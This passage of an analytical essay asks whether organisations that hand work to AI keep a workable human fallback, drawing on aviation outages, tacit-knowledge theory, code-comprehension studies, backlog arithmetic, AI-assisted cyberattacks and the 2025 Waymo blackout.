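Defenders of the original argument can accept nearly all of this evidence. Staff at Swanwick knew how to enter a flight plan, and Southwest's schedulers knew how to assign a crew, but they had too much to do in too little time. Defenders can therefore say that the airline and air traffic cases confirm the premise that people can't match a machine's volume, without rebutting the claims that AI takes over open-ended judgment and leaves no procedure behind. An insurer whose remaining staff can't tell a burst pipe from a slow leak would be worse off than NATS, because it couldn't properly settle even 60 claims an hour.

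The answer works for the airline and air traffic cases but not for the X-29, whose pilots had no manual procedure for stabilising the aircraft. A missing procedure is therefore not unique to AI. Loss of open-ended judgment is a better candidate for what sets AI apart, since none of these failures involved it. But delegating judgment removes the fallback only if the people who had that judgment leave or fall out of practice.

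If both sides are right, one remaining difference is how many tasks a single failure can affect. NATS runs about 270 systems, and on August 28 the others kept working while one was down. An organisation that uses the same AI model to read its mail, settle its claims and write its software could lose all three at once, and would then need people to take over each of them. Older automation had some shared points of failure, such as Hydro's IT platform, but a general-purpose model can be a shared point of failure for tasks that previously had nothing in common.

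AI may also take over the decisions that make a degraded mode bearable. In each of the aviation failures, automation handled particular tasks, and people could still decide how to cope without it. Specialists at NATS and Eurocontrol set the limits on traffic, and the panel called their experience crucial to making the best use of the remaining capacity. Other staff chose the 365 extra flights. Southwest's managers decided to cut the schedule to a third. These decisions take open-ended judgment, because nobody can list in advance every reason to put one flight ahead of another.

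Suppose the insurer's agents have been deciding which claims are urgent as well as settling them. When the agents stop, the few remaining supervisors have to find the families living in hotels among thousands of unread messages, and they may never have ranked claims before. They could end up handling the messages in order of arrival, which would waste much of their limited capacity. The aviation cases don't test this, because the people in them had kept the relevant experience.

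Preserving this ability should be much cheaper than preserving the whole department. NATS would have needed about 200 more people to process most of its flight plans by hand, but it already employed the specialists who decided how many aircraft could fly. The insurer might need only a handful of supervisors who regularly rank real claims without help from the agents. They would not clear the queue, but they would get answers to the families in hotels first.

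## Whether there is a procedure to go back to

The insurer could prepare its supervisors by writing down how the agents rank and settle claims. If the instructions were good enough, anyone could follow them when the agents stopped, and delegated judgment would leave a procedure behind, contrary to the argument. But long before AI agents existed, several writers explained why instructions for this sort of work tend to be inadequate.

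### Why judgment is hard to write down

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, sets out what would make a problem well structured. A machine must be able to apply a definite test of whether a solution is right. The solver must be able to represent the starting point, the goal, the steps between them and any knowledge that might bear on the problem. If the solution involves acting in the world, the solver also needs accurate predictions of what each action will do. All this must take only a practicable amount of computing and searching.

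Feeding a boiler comes close to meeting these conditions. Designing a house, one of Simon's examples, meets almost none of them. An architect starts without a definite test of a good house and can't list every material or shape that might be worth considering. Even with finished drawings, the architect can't fully predict how the building will turn out; Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked.

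Simon was one of the founders of AI research, and he didn't think such work was beyond a machine. In his account, the architect turns one vague problem into a series of definite ones. Thinking about the heating brings to mind the lowest outdoor temperature to expect and the rate at which the walls lose heat. With those figures, choosing a heating system is close to a calculation. A very large memory connects the small problems by supplying the few facts needed at each step.

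Simon gives no support to the idea that judgment is too mysterious to have a procedure. The practical difficulty is that a person needs a well-stocked memory to follow the procedure. An instruction in a claims manual to look for signs of a slow leak in the photograph helps only a reader who remembers what slow leaks look like.

An organisation can divide work so that each person has less to remember. Simon quotes a 1920s account of how the British navy designed a battleship. About fourteen departments worked on the details, each responsible for a part such as the guns or the engines, and they settled conflicts at round-table meetings. The insurer could likewise have one supervisor check the policies and a plumber check the invoices, though somebody would still have to notice when their answers conflicted.

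The philosopher Michael Polanyi doubted that people could write down everything in such a memory. "We can know more than we can tell," as Polanyi put it in *The Tacit Dimension*. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gives a rule for staying upright on a bicycle. A rider who starts to tip has to steer towards that side, along a curve whose radius r depends on the speed v and the angle of imbalance α:

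r ∝ v²/α

A cyclist going twice as fast needs a curve four times as wide to balance the same tilt. Knowing this doesn't help anyone ride, and most good cyclists have never heard of it.

Recognising things is similar. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in a lung X-ray, and even then they can't fully explain what they have learned to see. Somebody who learns a driving manual by heart still has to practise at the wheel until the instructions become habit. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, calls textbook knowledge of symptoms useless until the student learns to apply it at the bedside.

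Polanyi also held that all explicit knowledge depends on some skill that nobody has spelled out. If so, even the boiler attendant's page of instructions needs a reader who can recognise a valve and judge how hard to turn it. The instructions for the boiler and the claims desk then differ in how much practice a reader needs to follow them, which might be a few days for the boiler and several years for the claims desk.

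In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur applied a similar idea to software. He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding of how the program deals with the part of the world it serves, which he called a theory. Programmers who have this theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify why it is written that way, and see how best to change it when the world changes.

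Naur's main evidence is the history of a compiler that one group of programmers wrote and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full program and extensive notes on its design, and could ask the first group for advice. In several major cases, the second group proposed additions that would have spoiled the design because they ignored facilities described at length in the notes. The first group saw the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without such help, and after about ten years their additions had made its original structure ineffective.

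Naur concluded that it is "strictly impossible" to recover a program's theory from documents alone. His compiler story doesn't fully support that conclusion, because nobody in it tried to write the extension without advice, and the later programmers kept changing the compiler for a decade. Their additions were clumsy, but clumsy work is acceptable in a degraded mode, so documents that are inadequate for good work may still be enough in an emergency.

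### What a model leaves behind

An AI model's method is contained in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's answers are good, and not in a list of steps for settling a claim. Researchers can sometimes work out what some parts of a model respond to, but these findings are far from being instructions a supervisor could follow.

Strictly speaking, there is a complete procedure, because running a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers in a fixed order, which a person could do on paper. A model with 32 billion weights needs about 64 billion operations, roughly two per weight, for each word or part of a word it produces. A person doing one operation per second, without sleep, would take about 2,000 years to produce the first word. The procedure therefore fails Simon's condition that the work be practicable for whoever has to do it. The premise should be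 that AI leaves behind no procedure that *people can follow*.

Like Polanyi's cyclist, a model can do its work without an explanation of how it does it. Unlike a cyclist, it can be copied exactly, which is a great advantage if an organisation wants another machine as its fallback. But a copy doesn't help people who have to manage without a machine.

Asking the model to explain its method may not work either. Polanyi describes an experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but they couldn't identify those syllables when questioned. A model asked about a decision may give plausible reasons that had little to do with it.

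Naur argues that programmers take their theory of the program with them when they leave. If AI wrote the program, it's possible that nobody ever had such a theory.

### The old fallback was a person

One objection is that claims handlers never had a complete procedure either. When the insurer's computers failed twenty years ago, it relied on handlers who had dealt with many burst pipes, and they used the manual mainly for forms and spending limits. Medicine, law and claims handling all had a fallback before they were automated, even without a complete written procedure, because experienced people could do the work.

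If "procedure" means a document, the premise fails, because delegating work to AI can't deprive an organisation of a document it never had. The argument then holds only as a claim that delegation removes trained staff or lets their skills fade, and that no document can replace them.

The argument is more plausible when an organisation's experienced staff have left or fallen out of practice. How much open-ended judgment the work requires then affects how long a replacement takes to train. A plant that has lost its last boiler attendant can probably train another in weeks from the manual and the gauges, but an insurer that has lost its last claims handler has also lost the person who would have taught the next one.

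Polanyi and Naur both thought that this sort of knowledge passes from one person to another through guided practice. Naur wanted new programmers to work closely with colleagues who already had the theory, and compared this to learning to write or play an instrument. If they are right, a hiring gap that continues until the last teachers retire can do lasting damage.

AI might train people to do the work while it is still available. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised their scores on a later test, taken without it, by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mostly asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. People chose how to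 use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, an insurer that wants its AI agents to train a human reserve should probably set them up as tutors rather than expect trainees to learn by watching them settle claims.

### Standards, tests and guidelines

Professions do have written aids to judgment, such as CURB-65, a score doctors use when treating pneumonia. It gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A patient who scores 0 or 1 can often go home, while 3 or more suggests severe illness. A nurse could work out the score in minutes once the blood test was back. But somebody first has to diagnose the pneumonia, which may mean reading the kind of X-ray that Polanyi's medical students found so hard. Doctors also overrule the score, for instance when a frail patient has nobody at home to help.

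Legal tests tend to leave more open. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < PL

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing $50,000, it is negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than $500. The arithmetic is easy, but somebody has to decide which precautions to consider and where the 1 in 100 comes from.

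Some professional standards depend on the judgment of trained people. Under the traditional English test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would accept the treatment as proper, so nobody can apply the test without knowing what such doctors think.

Organisations keep their written guidance when they adopt AI, so it is an exaggeration to say that delegating judgment leaves them no procedure to go back to. The guidance turns part of an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one, so people with a little training can handle the plainer cases. That may be enough for a degraded mode if most cases are plain and the others can wait. For difficult cases, the guidance is written for experienced readers. It also goes out of date unless someone who understands the work revises it.

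### Procedures that AI writes

AI could also write the procedure. Experts are often too busy to document their work, but an AI system could produce a thousand illustrated pages overnight. It could write instructions for people, keep a log of its decisions or turn the rules into ordinary software.

The instructions would only need to lead people to acceptable decisions, even if they did not describe how the AI reaches its own. The insurer could check this by having staff use them on last month's claims, and the AI could then rewrite any passages that misled someone. This is consistent with Polanyi, who accepted that analysing the separate movements in a skill can help with training, though he thought such analysis was always incomplete. Good instructions should therefore shorten the training but not replace it, and nobody can tell from theory alone how much time they would save.

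A decision log would record what the agents decided on each claim and why. Courts' published judgments are a similar record, and lawyers argue from them by comparing a new case with old ones. The comparison is the hard part, and Naur held that no set of rules can capture which similarities matter, so a log may help an experienced handler much more than a newcomer. Staff would also need a way to search it without AI.

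Ordinary software doesn't need a skilled reader. Suppose the insurer has AI write a fixed-rule program that settles the simplest 40 percent of claims and leaves the rest in a queue. The program would work on the first morning of an outage, even if nobody at the insurer had ever seen a slow leak.

An organisation usually has to commission and test such fallbacks before the AI fails. But many organisations already use AI to write the software that does their daily work. If AI wrote the insurer's payroll program, the staff will still get paid when the AI is down, unless the program sends requests to the AI. Like Opus 4.8 during the suspension of Fable 5, the program is a fallback that nobody had to build as a safeguard. The argument is therefore much stronger for AI that makes each decision itself than for AI that writes programs to make decisions.

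### Running a program and changing it

The payroll program will pay everyone correctly until the tax rules change. Then somebody has to alter it, and if only the AI was able to do that, the insurer can still run the program without AI but can't change it. Naur called a program dead once the team that had its theory had broken up. It may keep producing useful results, and people discover that it is dead only when they need to change it and can't do so intelligently.

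A recent mathematical proof clearly shows the difference between the artifact and the ability. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. A version posted on November 25 had only 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein (2026) confirmed it with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

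Lean's checker is ordinary software, so mathematicians could still check a Lean proof on their own computers if every AI model disappeared. Simon noted in 1973 that a machine can test whether a proof is valid, but that finding one may take ideas from outside the problem's original terms.

Checking the proof does not show that people can explain why it works, tell which parts would survive if an assumption changed, or extend it to a related problem. At five seconds a line, eight hours a day with no days off, a mathematician would need about eight years just to read the 17 million lines. The shorter version would take about two weeks, so it is at least practical to start. Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

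Mathematicians may well come to understand the proof, and they can take their time, because the theorem will stay true. An insurer's claims program has to keep up with new policies, prices and kinds of fraud. If nobody could change it, it would probably start making expensive mistakes within months.

### How well people understand AI-written code

Software developers increasingly use the term *cognitive debt* for the gap between what people understand about a system and what they need to understand to work on it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, such as blog posts and company articles, in which practitioners discuss the problem. According to these accounts, the debt can build up unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests, and people discover it when they have to change or explain the code. The review doesn't estimate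 how common this is, and developers with bad experiences may be more likely to write about them.

Tavantzis and colleagues point out that it doesn't matter if one developer doesn't understand something, as long as someone else on the team does. They also describe software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey's distinction between cognitive debt, a loss of understanding among developers, and *intent debt*, a loss of recorded goals and reasons. AI can reduce intent debt by keeping good records, but people still have to study those records to understand the system.

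Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured the gap in an experiment with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java code alone, produced another with a chatbot, and read only the task description for a third. The experimenters then planted four errors in each of the participant's two pieces and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and participants had to find them without AI or any other help. The times in the table are estimates adjusted for differences in experience and skill.

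| Code | Planted errors found | Time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5 percent | 33 seconds |
| Written with the chatbot | 80 percent | 42 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9 percent | 87 seconds |

Participants said they remembered the original code for 59 percent of the errors they found in their own work, compared with 34 percent of those they found in code they produced with the chatbot. The loss of understanding was still fairly mild. The chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming per task, and participants then spent only half a minute longer looking for errors.

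The results on code that participants had never seen are the most informative about a fallback. AI had written that code for two of the three tasks, so many participants were much like outsiders who inherit AI-written work with a written description. They found two thirds of the errors, though about one in eight of the places they marked was not an error. That is better than one would expect if only a program's author could understand it. But each task involved a single short function, and finding a planted error is easier than redesigning a system. The chatbot's model was also small and weak by current standards, and people have much less to remember when an agent writes a whole system by itself.

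The experiment with the tic-tac-toe game used an agent, and the gap in understanding was larger. Students who used the agent were worse at recalling what their code contained and identifying what its parts were for. They were about as good as the chatbot group at predicting how the website would behave if a piece of the code changed. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves without learning the code. If the second explanation is right, they might be able to keep a service running and notice when it malfunctions, but have trouble repairing it.

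The same experiment gives a slight reason to doubt that AI-written explanations help people understand code. Among the 27 agent users, those whose code had a higher proportion of comments (notes for human readers) tended to understand it less well. The sample is too small to show that the comments did any harm, and some participants said comments had helped them find where to add new features.

Other studies differ on how much AI harms understanding. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17 percent lower on a later test without it, and they hadn't finished significantly faster. Those who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 21 people that found no major difference overall, although participants who let AI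 steer them struggled to understand the code and to apply what they had learned elsewhere.

### A test with outsiders

In most of these experiments, people answered questions about work they had just done, with or without AI. To test whether AI can leave a usable procedure behind, an experimenter would have to give outsiders only what the AI had written and ask them to do the work.

The insurer could hire people who had never handled a claim, give them an AI-written manual and a searchable log of past decisions, and switch off every AI tool. These newcomers would settle copies of real claims, and experienced handlers would grade the decisions without knowing who had made them. Other newcomers would work without the manual, to show how much of the result came from common sense. A third group would use a manual written by experienced handlers. Former handlers would work without a manual, to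 show how good the old fallback was.

All the groups would need some claims unlike any in the log, because routine claims alone would make the manual look better than it is. Halfway through, the insurer could also change the policy, perhaps to cover slow leaks that the customer couldn't have seen, and leave the participants to work out how to handle the claims. This would also test whether they could adapt the procedure.

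If the newcomers with the AI-written manual did no better than those without one, the fallback must have been the trained people, and the insurer would have to keep some of them. If the manual worked for plain claims but failed on odd ones, the insurer could keep just a few experienced handlers for the odd ones. But if the newcomers did nearly as well as the former handlers after a day or two, even on odd claims and after the change of policy, the insurer could recruit fallback staff from almost anywhere. The argument would then depend on whether the insurer could find enough people in time.

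## Whether people can absorb the volume

The number of people needed depends on how fast work arrives, how long the AI is down, and how much of the work can wait.

### How a backlog grows and clears

Suppose a cases arrive each day and people can complete h of them without AI. If a is larger than h, an outage of T days leaves a backlog of

(a − h)T

Once the AI is working again, the organisation can complete c cases a day. New cases keep arriving, so only the difference between c and a reduces the backlog. The number of days needed to clear it is

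backlog ÷ (c − a)

A hypothetical large insurer receives 6,000 claims a day and has 20 staff who can each settle 15 a day without AI, or 300 in total. If its AI agents stop for three days, the backlog grows by 5,700 claims a day and reaches 17,100. After the repair, the insurer can settle 7,500 claims a day, so the backlog shrinks by 1,500 a day and takes 11.4 days to clear.

It would take 400 staff to prevent any backlog. Smaller increases in staff do little to speed up the recovery, as the table shows.

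| Change to the example | Backlog when the AI returns | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,100 | 11.4 |
| 40 staff instead of 20 | 16,200 | 10.8 |
| AI that can settle 9,000 claims a day after the repair | 17,100 | 5.7 |
| AI that can settle only 6,300 a day after the repair | 17,100 | 57 |
| An outage of one day instead of three | 5,700 | 3.8 |

Doubling the staff shortens the recovery by about half a day, while doubling the AI's spare capacity halves the recovery time. An insurer that normally runs its AI close to full capacity could take two months to catch up. It might rent more capacity for a week, unless many other firms hit by the same outage are trying to do the same.

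But spare AI capacity helps only after the outage, so a family that needs a hotel room on the first night depends on the 20 staff.

### What can wait

For the insurer, load shedding means postponing claims. Its staff can settle 300 of the 6,000 claims that arrive each day, so they can keep up with the urgent ones if no more than 5 percent are urgent and somebody can identify them without AI.

Identifying the urgent claims may be the harder part. If it takes one minute to open a claim and decide whether it is urgent, sorting 6,000 claims takes 100 hours, a full eight-hour day for 12 or 13 people. The other seven or eight, at 15 claims each, can settle about 112, so the staff can keep up with the urgent claims only if they are fewer than 2 percent of the total. If sorting takes 96 seconds per claim, it takes the entire staff all day and leaves no time to settle any.

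The insurer could avoid most of this work with an online form that asks customers whether the home lacks running water and whether anyone has had to move out. Ordinary software could then put a claim first if either answer is yes. The form has to ask about facts, because many customers will say yes if it asks only whether their claim is urgent. Suppose 240 claims a day are urgent but 600 customers say theirs is. Staff who pick 300 of the 600 at random will reach only about half of the urgent claims.

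Such a form takes little effort to write, but somebody has to write it before the outage. The insurer's old claims department would not have had one, because its handlers read every claim.

Claims also become more urgent as they wait. A damp carpet can wait three days, but after three weeks there may be mould in the floor. If 3 percent of claims are urgent when they arrive and another 10 percent become urgent after a week, staff can easily manage the urgent claims for the first seven days. From the eighth day, about 780 claims a day need attention, minus the few that staff settled early. The 5 percent limit therefore applies only to short outages.

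### A return to 2024 at Anthropic

The invented insurer keeps 5 percent of its throughput. Some real organisations would keep less, at least if one counts output by volume.

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell its shares to the public. Citing the prospectus, Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to the company's code in September, and that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. A week later, Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported the second figure again from the updated prospectus.

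If the engineers went back to their 2024 methods, they would produce about 2 percent of their present volume (1 ÷ 45). That is an even smaller share than Swanwick staff could handle when typing in flight plans by hand. The 2024 methods were close to working without AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before its coding agent came out in February 2025.

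Without Claude, people would probably produce less than the 10 percent of today's volume that the 90 percent figure seems to leave them. A tenth of today's volume is 4.5 times what an engineer produced in 2024, and it seems unlikely that engineers now write that much more by hand. If they write as much by hand as they did then, Claude's share of the volume is about 98 percent, which is consistent with "more than 90". The two figures may also count different things. Montoro notes that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a single line or a whole set of changes. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* similarly notes that the share in an earlier claim may depend a lot on whether one counts short scripts that people run once and throw away.

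### Why code volume is a poor measure of value

Losing 98 percent of the code would reduce what the engineers achieve by less than 98 percent. When Anthropic reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter of 2026, it warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In March it had asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

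Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research the eightfold increase in code represents. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, along with thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. Kwa used a standard economic formula,

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code, β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and U is the increase in their total output. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is about 2.8. The formula assumes that AI does not speed up the rest of the job. Kwa presents the result as a personal view that some colleagues at METR don't share.

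With M at 45, the same formula gives 6.7. Researchers who lost their AI would then keep about 15 percent of their output, not 2 percent.

This estimate is much less reliable than Kwa's. The formula relies on an assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. By a mathematical coincidence, this assumption hardly matters when M is near 7.4, and Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. With M at 45, the same range of assumptions gives estimates from 3.7 to 12. Researchers would keep about 27 percent of their output if code is of little use without the other work, and about 8 percent if it can replace much of that work.

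AI may also use more lines than a person to do the same thing. Kwa's central estimate is that programmers in METR's first trial added 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the true ratio could be from 1.22 to 2.57. If 1.83 still applies, the increase at Anthropic is about 25-fold after adjusting for the extra lines. The formula then gives a fivefold increase in output, so the engineers would keep about a fifth of the adjusted increase.

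All these estimates are far above 2 percent, but most companies would still find it very hard to operate at a fifth of their normal output.

### Whether the extra output is needed

People who doubt that volume is a serious problem can point out that much AI output exists only because producing it takes so little effort. Kwa gives examples from METR, where people have used AI to diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, or to redo a project's entire statistical method for one quick check. Nobody would have done this work by hand, and people could stop doing it without losing much.

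Even valuable work can fall into this category. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic describes the fixes as work that would not have happened otherwise. The company had managed without them before, and it will keep their benefit even if it loses Claude. On this view, the right comparison is with what an organisation needs rather than what it now produces.

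The opposing view is that needs change once output costs less to produce. An insurer whose AI agents settle claims within the hour may start to promise a decision within a day. That promise attracts customers, some of whom keep less money aside for emergencies because of it. The insurer sells more policies without hiring anyone. After a few years it receives 6,000 claims a day instead of 1,000, all from customers who have paid for cover, so it can't drop the extra claims just because it once handled fewer.

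The volume of past work can also create a need for maintenance. An engineer who adds code at 45 times the 2024 rate produces in one year what would have taken 45 years. Somebody has to maintain whatever part of that code the company uses, and if the AI disappears, people have to do it at human speed.

Both views can be right about different parts of the same organisation's work, depending on whether anyone has come to rely on the output. An insurer could postpone internal reports that nobody reads, much as participants in the South Korean diary study postponed tasks, but it could not postpone handling its customers' claims.

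An organisation has some control over this, because it decides what to promise. In the invented example, if the insurer handles claims in order of arrival, the longest wait is about 2.9 days, even though the backlog takes 11.4 days to clear. It would therefore keep a promise to decide every claim within three days, but would be late with about 56,000 claims if it had promised one day. The insurer could promise three days and still settle most claims within the hour in normal times. That would preserve some of the slack that slower work used to provide, but a competitor might win its customers by promising a decision within one day.

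### Volume that other people impose

During an outage, an organisation can postpone work it chose to do, such as writing reports, more easily than work whose volume it can't control, such as responding to cyberattacks.

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. Its blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns software originally designed to test an organisation's defences, which attackers now use to run AI agents. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency said AI was making attacks faster, larger in scale, more persistent and cheaper, and that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents.

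Three weeks earlier, officials had said they were not yet seeing more exploitation, although software makers were finding far more flaws. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Each fix makes software safer, but organisations that use it have to install the updates and check that nothing else breaks. Anthropic had already observed that AI had moved the bottleneck in cyber defence from finding flaws to fixing them fast enough.

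The backlog formula fits attacks badly because it treats the arrival rate as unaffected by the outage, while attackers can wait for an outage before they act. If fraudsters learn that the insurer's agents are down and send in 3,000 false claims a day, arrivals rise from 6,000 to 9,000 a day. The backlog after three days is then 26,100, and clearing it takes 17.4 days even if the false claims stop as soon as the agents return. Fraudsters can also read the online form and falsely say that they have no running water.

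Attackers may still have their own AI when a defender loses access. The NCSC said many attackers use cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers. An outage at a commercial provider may stop some resold access, but an open model on the attacker's own computer will keep working. Defenders working by hand may then face attacks at machine speed.

Load shedding is risky here as well. A security team that can examine only 5 percent of its alerts may miss the one real intruder, who won't wait for the backlog to clear. The team may do better to choose a safe stop by disconnecting its most valuable systems until the AI is working again.

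Because the attackers in the NCSC's warning exploit familiar weaknesses, an organisation can reduce the number of attacks that need a human response by fixing those weaknesses in advance. It can use AI for this while AI is available, and the repairs will still protect it during an outage. But the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* cautions that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an agent crashes a computer, while a defender's agent could bring down the service it is supposed to protect.

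Some of the volume that outsiders send an organization would shrink if everyone lost AI at once. An employer that receives 2,000 job applications because applicants use AI to write them might then receive only 200. People could therefore have less to process after a general withdrawal of AI than during an outage at a single firm, though attackers might keep using their own copies.

### The San Francisco blackout

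A sudden rise in work can overwhelm people even while the AI keeps working. On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation before going ahead.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests for confirmation rose sharply and a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion on already overcrowded streets. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars that froze mid-ride, and videos of several standing in the road with their hazard lights flashing.

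Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution soon after it began operating, and they had worked in smaller power failures. Its account gives no figures for the requests, the delays or the staff who answered, so it isn't enough to apply the backlog formula to that day. Invented numbers can still show the basic problem. Suppose 1,000 cars make an average of 100 requests an hour in total, for unrelated reasons. The hourly total will nearly always stay between 70 and 130, so a team that can answer 130 an hour is large enough. If a blackout makes every car ask once within the same hour, the team needs almost eight hours to answer them all.

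Averages from ordinary days are therefore a poor guide to how many people a fallback needs. The insurer has the same problem with storms, which burst many pipes at once and might also cut power to the computers that run its agents.

The order of the answers matters too. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so particular cars might need to be freed first. Staff who handle each request separately could spend time on a car that still can't move because another is in front of it. In that case, people who understand the whole jam could clear it with fewer answers.

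As the blackout continued, city officials asked residents to stay off the roads. Waymo suspended its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups. It then began to give the cars more information about power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively by themselves, rather than promising to hire more people to answer requests.

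This is a sensible repair, since the cars had already crossed thousands of such junctions. In the formula, it reduces a instead of increasing h. But it also gives people less practice at judging dark junctions, so they may be less ready to help if the cars' new instructions are wrong in an unusual blackout.

### Measuring the urgent share and the unaided rate

An organisation can usually find its arrival rate and its AI's capacity in its software's records. It probably doesn't know what share of its work is urgent or how many cases its staff can complete without AI, and it also needs those numbers to tell whether staff could keep up with essential work.

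An organization can estimate the urgent share of its cases from past ones. Staff could take a few hundred at random and judge what harm a delay of one day, three days or two weeks would have done in each. The sample should include cases from both bad and quiet weeks, because a storm may raise both the number of claims and the share that are urgent. Cases that attackers or fraudsters might send need a separate estimate, since their number could change as soon as the AI fails.

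Finding the unaided rate requires a drill. The organisation has to switch off the AI for the people taking part, including any AI inside their search tools and email, and give them copies of real cases. It should check the quality of their decisions, because people can settle claims faster if they accept more mistakes, and it should include the time they spend sorting cases. The drill should last several days, since staff can work late on the first evening but can't keep that up for two weeks.

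The results may be well below what managers expect. Suppose the insurer finds that only 14 of its 20 staff can still settle claims unaided, and that they each manage 10 a day instead of 15. Its human capacity is then 140 claims a day instead of the expected 300. If 4 percent of its 6,000 daily claims are urgent and its form identifies them correctly, it needs to settle 240 a day, which takes 24 people, ten more than it has. Settling all 6,000 by hand would take 600 people.

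## How quickly a loss must be noticed and covered

Most of the work at the insurer with 20 staff and 6,000 claims a day can wait. If its claims agents stop at nine in the morning, most customers are no worse off at ten, whereas a person or an automatic cutoff may have to respond within minutes when a boiler's level controller fails. This supports the doubt that losing a natural degraded mode matters much. A fallback that takes a day to assemble is good enough for work that can wait a day, and some work can simply stop until the AI returns, which would be a safe stop that nobody had to build.

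### How long a plant, a car and a claims desk can wait

Chemical engineers calculate how long they have. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the time between an alarm and a dangerous event, if nobody intervenes, as

(dangerous value − alarm value) ÷ rate of change

Akintoye and Harrow use the example of a distillation column that normally runs at 0.6 bar above atmospheric pressure. Its alarm is set at 0.9 bar, and its maximum allowable pressure is 5.3 bar. If a closed valve made the pressure rise by half a bar a minute (an invented rate), it would reach the maximum just under nine minutes after the alarm. Industry guidance recommends allowing an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to notice a safety alarm, understand it, decide what to do and act. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults in the column and its equipment, and all three left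 far less time than that.

Such a plant needs an emergency shutdown that works without a person. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises keeping it independent of the ordinary controls. In its guidance, the regulator typically assumes that an operator will fail to take the right action about one time in ten, even in a well-designed system.

The equivalent for a self-driving car is a *minimal risk condition*. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over, and the car keeps driving for at least several seconds after requesting a takeover. At Level 4, the car must reach the minimal risk condition by itself. It might pull onto the shoulder and call for assistance,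 or just stop in its lane. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper about what a car should do after such a stop, notes that the hard shoulder usually involves the least risk, while stopping in a motorway lane is usually unsafe. This safe stop also has to be engineered, because a car that has lost its main power supply can reach the shoulder only if it has a backup.

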